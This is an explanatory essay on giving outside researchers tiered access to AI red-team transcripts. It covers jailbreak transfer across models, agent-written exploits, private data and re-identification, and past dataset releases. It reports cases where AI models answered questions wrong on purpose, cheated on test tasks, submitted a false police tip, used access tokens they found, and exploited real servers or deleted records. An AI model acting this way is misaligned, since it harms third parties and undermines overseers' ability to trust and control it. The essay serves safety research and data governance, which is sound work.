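# Tiered access to sensitive AI red-team transcripts for outside researchers

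## What is a red-team transcript, and why do outside researchers ask for it?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, usually with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Armies and computer-security firms did it long before AI developers. A 2023 US executive order described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition. The tester tries to make a model do something harmful or forbidden, such as explaining how to make a poison or breaking into a computer. Testers can be the developer's own staff, outside experts, or other AI models that generate attacks automatically.

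A red-team transcript is the full record of one red-teaming session. Developers and government testing institutes hold thousands of these records, but outsiders seldom see any beyond a few published collections. Safety researchers would like access, but some transcripts contain working methods of attack, and some contain facts about real people. Tiered access is one proposed solution. The data holder, meaning the body that keeps the transcripts and decides who may see them, sorts the material into tiers, each with its own conditions on who may read it, where, and what they may take away.

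### What a transcript holds

The simplest red-team transcript is a chat in which the tester types prompts and the model answers for a few rounds. Ahmad and colleagues list what OpenAI commonly has its testers write down: the prompts and answers, the category of the problem, a risk level (such as low, medium or high), and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. All of this may fit on a page or two.

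An agent leaves a much bigger record. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, running a command or opening a web page, for example, and uses each result to choose its next step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide its record into inputs (the task, the rules and the list of tools), execution (the loop) and outputs (the final submission and its grade). At each step of the loop, the model usually writes a chain of thought, which is its reasoning before it answers or acts, then calls a tool and receives the result, including any error messages. They also want the grader's instructions and decision kept with the outputs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, add timestamps, changes to files and network requests.

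Developers measure this text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking exercise, about as much text as twenty novels. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that it had let agents use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

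Nobody reads such records from end to end. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts from a hacking incident at OpenAI, which were "often many millions of tokens" long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. Outside researchers therefore get little from the files unless they also have the computing power to search them. A related problem is that the data holder's staff have probably not read everything they are about to share.

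### An invented session

In an imaginary example, a software company has bought a customer-service agent that can open files and run code. A tester wants to know whether she can talk it into attacking the company's own systems. The test lasts forty turns, where a turn is one message or one action by the agent. The tester's name is at the top of the record.

At turn 4 she pastes in a real customer's email, with the customer's name, address and complaint, to make the job look ordinary. At turn 9 the agent opens a settings file and prints its contents, including an access key, which is a long password that lets programs into the company's online storage. At turn 15 she asks for the attack, and the agent refuses. Over the next six turns she uses a jailbreak, which is wording or a sequence of messages that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It works, and it would work for many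 other requests too. Between turns 22 and 36 the agent discovers a flaw in a widely used software library and writes an exploit for it, which is code or a set of steps that uses a flaw to break into or misuse software. The library's maintainers don't know about the flaw, so no fix exists.

The agent's chain of thought appears throughout the record. It includes speculation about whether this is a test, a plain-English explanation of the flaw and, a few lines later, the customer's name. Turn 40 contains the grade (attack succeeded, high risk) and the tester's note on why she thinks the jailbreak worked.

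A red-team transcript can contain an attack that no human had worked out beforehand. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws during testing, some in widely deployed software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two models that broke into a simulated company network by routes the testers had not planted. There is less evidence that transcripts contain access keys. AISI's guide to Inspect Scout, a program for searching transcripts, includes a worked example that searches for the words "password", "secret" and "token", which at least suggests that people expect to find them.

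### Three kinds of sensitive content

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on technology policy, identified three risks of outside access in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024): risks to privacy, risks to trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and the risk of lawsuits against researchers. For transcripts, trade secrets and misuse are better treated separately, because leaked trade secrets and leaked information that enables misuse hurt different people and call for different remedies.

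| Part of the session | Kind of content | Who suffers from a leak | What protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Helps an attacker | Anyone a misused model could harm | Few, vetted readers until the developer blocks it |
| Exploit | Helps an attacker | Everyone who runs the library | Few, vetted readers until a repair is in place |
| Access key | Helps an attacker | The software company | Cancelling the key |
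| Tester's name | Private data | The tester | Removing the name, or asking her |
| Customer's email | Private data | The customer | Removing it, or putting an invented one in its place |
| Chain of thought | Trade secret, with traces of all the rest | The developer first, then the others | Confidentiality terms, limits on quotation, a search for the traces |

Material that helps an attacker is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak that few people know can speed up misuse. Removing names doesn't reduce this risk, because an exploit works just as well without them. The risk depends on who reads the material and whether anyone has fixed the vulnerability yet. An access key is easier to deal with because the company can make it useless by canceling it.

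With private data, by contrast, the harm depends on the link to a person, so removing the link removes most of the harm. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out personal information as a routine step in preparing logs. But the people concerned are not equally able to consent. The tester took the job and can consent to publication or refuse it. A user whose conversation ends up in a test set might also be asked, if anyone can still reach them. The customer in the example is a third party who doesn't know the test took place.

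Transcripts can also expose trade secrets, since a model's raw reasoning may give rivals clues about its training or text with which to train an imitation. METR's investigators read the raw reasoning of the agents they studied and quoted more than 100 passages of it in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures about the volume of data. A confidentiality agreement can address much of this risk, since a vetted academic who signs one is not a competitor. But trade secrecy is also the easiest reason for withholding text to stretch, because the company citing it may be the one the text embarrasses. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers could rely on that statement only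 because METR had seen the unredacted text.

Kirgis and colleagues mention that developers also object to publishing logs because of contamination. Published logs can reveal a test's answers, and future models may then learn them in training, which would spoil the test but not directly hurt anyone.

### What outsiders can do with the full record

The usual substitute for a transcript is a summary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's promise to publish "summaries of related Capability and Safeguards reports when we deploy a model", without the sensitive details. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever received even the chain of thought, and the developer decided how much they saw. METR's investigation later that year, which OpenAI had invited, was an exception.

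A summary is hard to check. If a developer reports that its model failed a test of dangerous skills, the model may have lacked the skill or failed on purpose, and the score would be the same. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good result would bring a penalty. Only someone who can read the reasoning will catch that. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. The review also found many cases of cheating. This method can't establish more than a probable conclusion, since a model can leave things out of its written reasoning.

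Full records also let someone else regrade the work. Kirgis and colleagues did this with τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated airline customers. They looked first for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse. They then had AI judges compare the logs with the official answers, and finally checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without them, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents reliably solved about ten tasks both before and after the correction, so the faulty tasks had added almost nothing but failures to the published score.

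Test scores can also overstate what an agent can do. METR (2026) found that in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, the agent had cheated. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used transcript review to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

Transcripts can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for, since a summary covers only the questions its writer thought of. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, of agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. A pass rate alone would have counted those attempts as lack of skill. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo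 scored roughly the same on the airline test, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules about four times as often.

Most of these discoveries came from people reading the logs of tests they had run themselves, so they support outside access only indirectly. The case of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, supports it more directly. AgentHarm's error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Dubois and colleagues note that this was discovered only later, and they credit a different team, at the research lab Transluce. The flaw is small, but it casts doubt on every refusal the test recorded, and a summary would probably have left out the file path.

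Transcripts have limits as evidence. METR estimated that more than 7% of those it studied contained falsified entries, and most had small gaps. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR also wants to run the models itself and interview staff.

Finally, outside researchers can use transcripts to build defences. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took prompts that testers had written to test the image generator DALL-E 3, used GPT-4 to produce many variations, and checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each request in the enlarged set. Outsiders could build and test filters the same way if they had the prompts. They could not do so with a summary of the forty-turn session, which might say only that the agent complied after six persuasive messages.

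So a researcher who builds defences needs the exact wording that an attacker would want. Other researchers need less. Someone re-grading the forty-turn session needs the grader's decision and the agent's actions, probably including the exploit, to check whether the exploit worked, but doesn't need the customer's address or a live access key. Someone counting refusals could do without the exploit. NTIA similarly said of AI systems in general that a study of unlawful discrimination may need only inputs and outputs, while judging what a malicious user could do with an advanced model may take far deeper access.

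## What harm could a leaked transcript do, and how long would the danger last?

The harm from a leaked jailbreak depends on how many models it works on and how soon developers block it. A jailbreak that works on only one version of one model becomes useless when the developer retires that version. One that works on most models, including those people run on their own computers, could stay useful for years.

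### Does a jailbreak for one model work on others?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to, among other things, refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models trained by the same procedure would fail on the same jailbreaks.

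They pretrained 75 models, three on each of 25 bodies of text. They then put each model through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections 20 times on every model, and an AI judge recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

| Measure | Same pretraining run, safety training repeated | New pretraining run, same text | New pretraining run, different text |
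|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models' failures, prompt by prompt | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Share of one model's reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

A reliable jailbreak here is one that got past the model at least nine times in ten. The first two rows support the paper's title. A new pretraining run changes which prompts work, and changing the pretraining text as well makes little further difference. The ranking of attacks changes too. Among 91 jailbreak templates (wordings that can wrap many different requests), in only 27% of pairs was the best template for a given model still the best after a new pretraining run on the same text.

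But the third row matters more for a leak, because an attacker needs only a prompt that works, while a tester looking for a model's worst weakness has to test each new model. The prompts that most often broke one model broke a separately trained one about 93% as often. A leaked collection of successful jailbreaks would therefore have remained mostly useful across these models, even though nobody could have predicted which jailbreak would work best.

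These models had only a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and commercial ones are far larger. A model that doesn't refuse also hasn't necessarily given useful help. The judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, which the team's own audit corrected to about 28%. Those errors probably don't explain the gap between shared and separate pretraining runs, because two of the researchers found the same gap when they labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models by hand.

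Jailbreaks seem to transfer less well between models from different makers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, built harmful prompts on one model and tried them on others. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average, which is still useful to an attacker who can try several prompts. In an example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a jailbreak prompt built to target a 70-billion-parameter model also drew unsafe answers from a model several hundred times smaller. This is weak evidence, because the small model, released in 2022, was never trained to refuse. The same paper explores whether defenders could also use transfer, by having small models help spot jailbreaks before they reach a large one.

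Chang and colleagues also found that a model's failure rates can identify its pretraining run. Using the rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts, they picked the correct run from 75 candidates 98% of the time. So removing a model's name from a large set of transcripts may not hide which model it was. However, a reader would need many attempts at each prompt, and the team didn't test models that had gone through different kinds of safety training.

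### How long does a jailbreak last?

There is less evidence on how long jailbreaks last. The 93% figure describes what survives by chance, since the researchers gave every model the same safety training and didn't try to block the prompts that had worked. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the next version to refuse it, or add a filter that screens messages.

Results from OpenAI suggest that defenses against jailbreaks can improve a lot between one model and the next. On the company's set of jailbreak tests for hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths, to 8.5%. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and the results don't track individual jailbreaks over time, so a leaked jailbreak could be among the 8.5%.

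A developer can protect only the models it still controls. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A jailbreak for such a model keeps working for as long as people keep those copies, although it matters less as the model falls behind newer ones.

Someone can also use harmful transcripts to train models to comply with harmful requests, even after the original jailbreak has been blocked.

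### Why exploits are different

Once a software maintainer publishes a fix for a flaw, users who install the fix are safe from the exploit, no matter how many people have read the transcript. Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely because a model that refuses one wording may accept a slightly different one.

But users are often slow to install a published fix. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that security teams had every reason to fix quickly, because attackers were exploiting them in edge devices such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways between a company's network and the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

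The best-known leaked exploit caused widespread harm even though a fix was already available. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit for it, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. In May, two months after the fix, the WannaCry worm used that exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, by Europol's estimate, and disrupted hospitals across England. The worm's creators didn't have to find the flaw themselves, because an institution had lost control of its secret collection of exploits.

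In the forty-turn session described earlier, the danger would be greatest before the library's maintainers knew about the flaw. After the fix, it would fall quickly for well-run systems but slowly for neglected ones. Publishing a fix can raise the risk for a while, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. A working exploit in a leaked transcript would then save them the work of writing their own.

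### Original security research in test records

A leak matters mainly because transcripts can contain attacks that testers did not plant. In older hacking tests, the designers planted a weakness for the model to find, so they knew roughly what a successful transcript would contain. The test that AISI reported on in December 2026 had no planted weakness, so its designers lacked that knowledge.

The test network, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The agents started on a machine with no login details for the company's network. They had to obtain the scrambled password for the main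 administrator account in the research department's part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

How the two newer models did it matters more for deciding who may read the transcripts, because a transcript of such a run is much like a security researcher's notebook. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier test networks.

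The test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, no person or AI defended the network, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. The result is therefore a poor guide to how easily the models could break into a real company, but the research in the transcripts is no less original. Two other conditions affect how useful that research would be to a thief. The machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onward, so some techniques may already fail on an up-to-date system. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, a shortcut that wouldn't exist elsewhere.

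Other tests use products that people depend on. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39% of the hard tasks, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model found previously unknown flaws, including exploitable ones in browsers and operating systems. The transcripts of those tests presumably contain the product names and the exploits. Leaking one before the makers had fixed the flaw would be much worse than leaking a Zero Energy transcript.

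### How strangers end up in the files

A leaked transcript can harm people who never took part in the test. The customer whose email the tester pasted into the forty-turn session was hypothetical, but agents with internet access now bring information about real third parties into test records, even when no tester adds it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several such cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting of someone near the street named on the page, and submitted it. Its instructions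 ruled out logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

The model sent the tip on July 18, but Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28. For about ten weeks, the company held a record that connected a real homicide to a fabricated witness statement. If it had shared the file with researchers during that time, its staff would have had no reason to treat it as sensitive.

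In another case, Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file of a local government's online property map, found working access tokens in it and used them. This real case closely resembles turn 9 of the invented session, in which the agent prints a live key from a settings file. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaking an organisation's name from records like these would harm more than its privacy, because attackers would learn where the exploit works.

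According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic considers the practical effects of the October cases minor and knows of none in which a model reached customers' data. Models did reach such data in some earlier cases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data during a test, because the company happened to share its name with the fictional target. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of one hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access for that exercise.

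Data holders can miss such records even when they search for them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of them that contained a fourth incident, and the company did not notice until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for an AI reviewer, and the company found no other case of similar severity. But it was looking for models that had attacked real systems, and nobody has published a count of the test records that contain a stranger's name or address.

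### Working out who a record is about

Removing names protects people less well than it used to, because language models are good at working out who a de-identified record is about, which is called re-identification. A later section covers how data holders remove names.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to try to identify some of the scientists. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications, which gave the authors' names and in some cases pointed to a single person. Li needed only a few prompts in ordinary English. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because each step looked harmless when Li asked for it separately.

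Scientists are easy targets because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names, but Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) got similar results with ordinary internet users in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system extracted clues about identity from a pseudonymous account's posts, searched a second collection for people who fitted those clues, and compared the most likely candidates. In one experiment it matched users of the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles, and in others it matched the two halves of Reddit accounts that the researchers had split. At best, it found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. At that level of accuracy, the best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

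The researchers needed to know the correct matches, so for the LinkedIn test they used people who had linked their two profiles themselves. Such people are probably less careful about anonymity than most. The accounts also held far more personal text than one customer's email would. For red-team transcripts, the tester may be in more danger than the customer. She might write thousands of words over a project, including notes on her reasoning, and she may have published on the same subject under her own name. But much of what a tester types is role-play, and the details she gives about herself may be false.

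Both studies used models from early 2026 or before. Anyone who gets hold of a leaked transcript can try again with each new model.

### Would attackers have it anyway?

A common argument for openness is that most of this material adds little to what attackers already have. The usual form of the argument comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which holds that open-weight models should be judged by marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible compared with what people could already do with existing tools. Applied to transcripts, the argument is that leaking a jailbreak does no new harm if it is already online, or if any competent attacker could produce an equally good one in an afternoon.

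Some material would clearly do little harm if it leaked. All the prompts that Chang and colleagues used came from published collections, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from seeing them in a leaked transcript. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also warns that attackers can develop their own jailbreaks on open models and then use them on larger commercial ones.

The argument has also become stronger for exploits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Models from more than one company have such abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete an earlier AISI attack simulation, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If original security research costs so little, restricting access to the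 results may seem pointless.

But AISI got those prices with the models' safeguards off, and members of the public don't have that access. An attacker who wanted the same work from GPT-6 Astra would first have to get past the refusals, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. The transcript of a test without safeguards contains the kind of output those safeguards are meant to withhold, and a thief could read it without an account.

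A transcript also shows an attacker where to look. An attacker with a capable model and a few hundred dollars still has to choose a target, and most attempts at well-defended software will fail. A record of a successful attack names the product, perhaps with its version, and leaves out the dead ends that would have used up the attacker's budget. Even an attacker who could eventually find the same flaw gains much more by learning of it a month before the fix than a month after.

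So the ease of finding flaws seems a better argument for short embargoes than for no controls at all. If attackers are likely to find a flaw soon, the maintainers need to hear about it at once, and after they have fixed it and most users have updated, there is little reason to keep restricting the transcript. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks that developers have blocked on the models that matter. But someone has to check, so a data holder who argues that release adds little risk should be able to show where the jailbreak is already public or which update closed the flaw. Saying that attackers could probably work it out is a guess, and the person making it rarely suffers the consequences if it is wrong.

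The argument is weakest for private data. The Philadelphia page was public, so a transcript that only copied it would expose little. But the customer's complaint was in one company's inbox until the tester pasted it into the session, and no attacker could have generated it with a model, so nearly all the harm to that customer from a leak would be marginal harm.

The harm to the customer also lasts longer than the danger from an exploit. Once the library's maintainers fix the flaw from the forty-turn session, the exploit stops working on each system as users install the update, and a leaked copy eventually becomes mostly of historical interest. The software company can cancel its access key in a minute. The customer can change her email address, but she can't make people who have read her complaint forget that she wrote it. If her name was removed from the leaked copy, someone may still be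 able to work it out years later with a better model.

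## How have transcripts been released so far, and what was removed first?

Data holders have no agreed way of publishing red-team transcripts. Since 2022, they have variously offered open downloads, required users to accept a licence or apply for access, redacted files, published only totals, or released nothing. They have also disagreed about whether the attacker's words or the model's answers are the dangerous part.

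### Open downloads

In 2022 Anthropic published transcripts of 38,961 attacks on its own models for anyone to download. About 300 crowdworkers had chatted with the models and tried to get them to say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Each record contains the whole conversation, the worker's description of the attack and rating of its success, an automatic harmlessness score, and an arbitrary number in place of the worker's name. Anthropic had told the workers it might publish their transcripts without names and warned them not to enter personal details.

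The team reasoned that releasing the data could help others build safety filters, and that few could afford to collect it themselves, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. But someone could also use the transcripts to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use. The team also listed the risk of bad press, which companies seldom give in writing as a reason for secrecy. After consulting academics and people from three other companies, it decided that the benefits were greater, but it regretted having "made this decision in a vacuum" and asked for a neutral forum to discuss such releases.

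The decision to release the transcripts looks reasonable in hindsight, largely because of what they contained. The most common attacks were attempts to elicit discriminatory, offensive or violent text, and the team saw no requests for malicious code. A collection of the same size consisting of sessions like the forty-turn example would be far more dangerous.

Some competition organisers have been just as open. In a 2024 contest, teams tried to extract a secret from a language model, and the organisers published the chats under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. They argue in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) that the narrow subject kept the risk very limited. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) covers a larger contest, in which competitors wrote emails with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI email assistant. Its organisers published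 461,640 submissions under the same licence but acknowledged that the data might help people attack real systems. Both groups had warned contestants that their entries might become public.

Open collections are easy to combine. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. They took requests from 31 public red-team datasets, had Claude rewrite each one along with a harmless counterpart, and disguised the pairs using 257 public jailbreak templates and other methods. Getting permission from 31 data holders would probably have taken months.

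### How gated releases work

Only people who accept terms or get the data holder's approval can download a gated release. Hugging Face, a website many researchers use to share models and datasets, offers both kinds of gating. Visitors can read a description of Hugging Face's *ShareGPT90K*, a collection of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations, but they must log in, accept conditions and share their contact details to open the files. A dataset's owner can approve every request automatically or review each one by hand, and can ask applicants extra questions, such as where they work. The owner can also withdraw someone's access later, which stops further downloads but doesn't delete existing copies.

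*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was released under click-through terms. It contains a million conversations between the public and 25 models, collected on a free website. It isn't a red-team collection, but many users tried to jailbreak the models. The team removed what personal information it could and deliberately kept the unsafe conversations. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 54,427 conversations, and the team expected that the filter had missed others. The researchers used the unsafe conversations to build a test of 50 jailbreak conversations, which succeeded 16% of the time against the most resistant model and 74% against the least resistant.

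Anyone who takes the data accepts a licence. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), the licence forbids trying to identify people or sharing the data, and requires suitable safety filters. It allows commercial use.

WildChat's licence terms became looser after publication. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, collected the dataset's million conversations by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. The conference page for *WildChat* gives the original terms as the institute's ImpACT licences, which restrict how people use and share the data. By August 2024, *WildFeedback* (2024) listed WildChat under an Open Data Commons licence that mainly requires users to credit the source. WildChat-4.8M, the later version used in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), has the same licence.

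Approving each request by hand is stricter. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes a plan to publish the project's code openly but release its 1,942 prompts only to "bona fide researchers" doing defensive work. Most of the prompts ask a model to write malicious software. The team promised to give the maintainers of the four source collections 14 days' notice before opening access, and to remove prompts within 30 days if their original authors objected.

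This gate doesn't keep much from attackers, because every prompt came from an earlier public benchmark, and 1,149 of the 1,942 came from two sources with MIT licences. The team sorted the prompts by having five AI models vote on whether each one asked for working code or only for information. A rejected applicant could find the prompts elsewhere but would have to repeat the sorting.

### What a gate cannot stop

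Once someone has downloaded a file, the gate can't stop them from copying it, posting it under another name, searching it for people they know or training a model on it. The data holder has the downloader's contact details and may have grounds for a legal complaint, but if approval was automatic, nobody has checked that the details are genuine.

Copies also spread without bad intent. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) searched Hugging Face for red-team datasets and found that many of the lower-ranked results duplicated better-known ones. UMass Unity, a university computing cluster, downloaded its copy of WildChat in July 2024 from another user's re-upload, according to its *Wildchat* page. If the Allen Institute later withdrew a conversation, it would have no reason to know that the cluster held a copy.

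Hugging Face's *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection of 244,484 publicly shared conversations, requires users to agree not to redistribute the data and to delete any conversation that the maintainers tell them has been removed. The maintainers can use their contact list to send these notices, but they can't see whether anyone deletes anything, and they can't notify someone who got the data from someone else.

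This may be enough for transcripts that would only embarrass a developer or spoil a test. It would not protect the forty-turn session well before a fix exists, since one careless recipient could make the exploit public.

### Redacted release and export controls

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, released its Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) collection with the paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). The collection contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations in which experienced testers beat defences designed to resist jailbreaks. Scale AI published the testers' messages, tactics and notes, but first removed every answer from the models and much of the material on biological, chemical and computer attacks.

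Lawyers helped remove material because US export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover, among other things, civilian technology with military uses. A file on a public website is available in almost every country. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so a data holder may need the same screening even before it shares transcripts with a few vetted researchers.

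Scale AI argued that MHJ added little risk because many collections of human-written jailbreaks were already circulating. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's main finding. Against three defences, the human jailbreaks succeeded between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. Against a fourth, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, while earlier automated attacks had failed completely. Publishing jailbreaks that were so much more effective than the alternatives tested probably helped attackers somewhat. The risk was still limited, because the defences protected a small model and Scale AI told the defences' creators about the results before release.

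Removing the model's answers greatly limits what researchers can learn. The testers usually needed several turns, and their later messages responded to what the model had just written. A reader of MHJ sees only the testers' side of these exchanges and can't check whether the model's final answer was dangerous or only appeared to be.

### Totals first, transcripts later

Organisers can also publish statistics immediately and withhold the conversations, as they did after a public red-teaming event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House account, describes the event as the first of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* lists 21 challenges, in which participants looked for bias, potential harms and security flaws in models from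 leading companies.

The companies had early use of the data. KQED reported that they would use it to make their systems safer and release some information publicly early the next year. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, gave only totals, such as 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations. A later report, republished as OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, announced a "semi-public" dataset on the code-sharing site GitHub. By June 2025, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) could cite a DEF CON 31 red-teaming dataset on Kaggle, an open data site.

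The delay gave developers several months to block the attacks that had worked. But the companies had announced a rough date for the release, which is a weaker safeguard than setting a condition, such as fixing the problems first.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has published aggregate results but has not promised to publish the transcripts. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as plain text and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons published an overall result for each model, and averages across all models for each type of harm and attack. It withheld the attack prompts, templates and code, and the names of the jailbreaks.

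MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. It also wanted to stop developers from training their models on the test. The second reason seems stronger here because all the jailbreaks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so attackers can already find most of them. But a developer who knew which ones were in the test could block those and little else.

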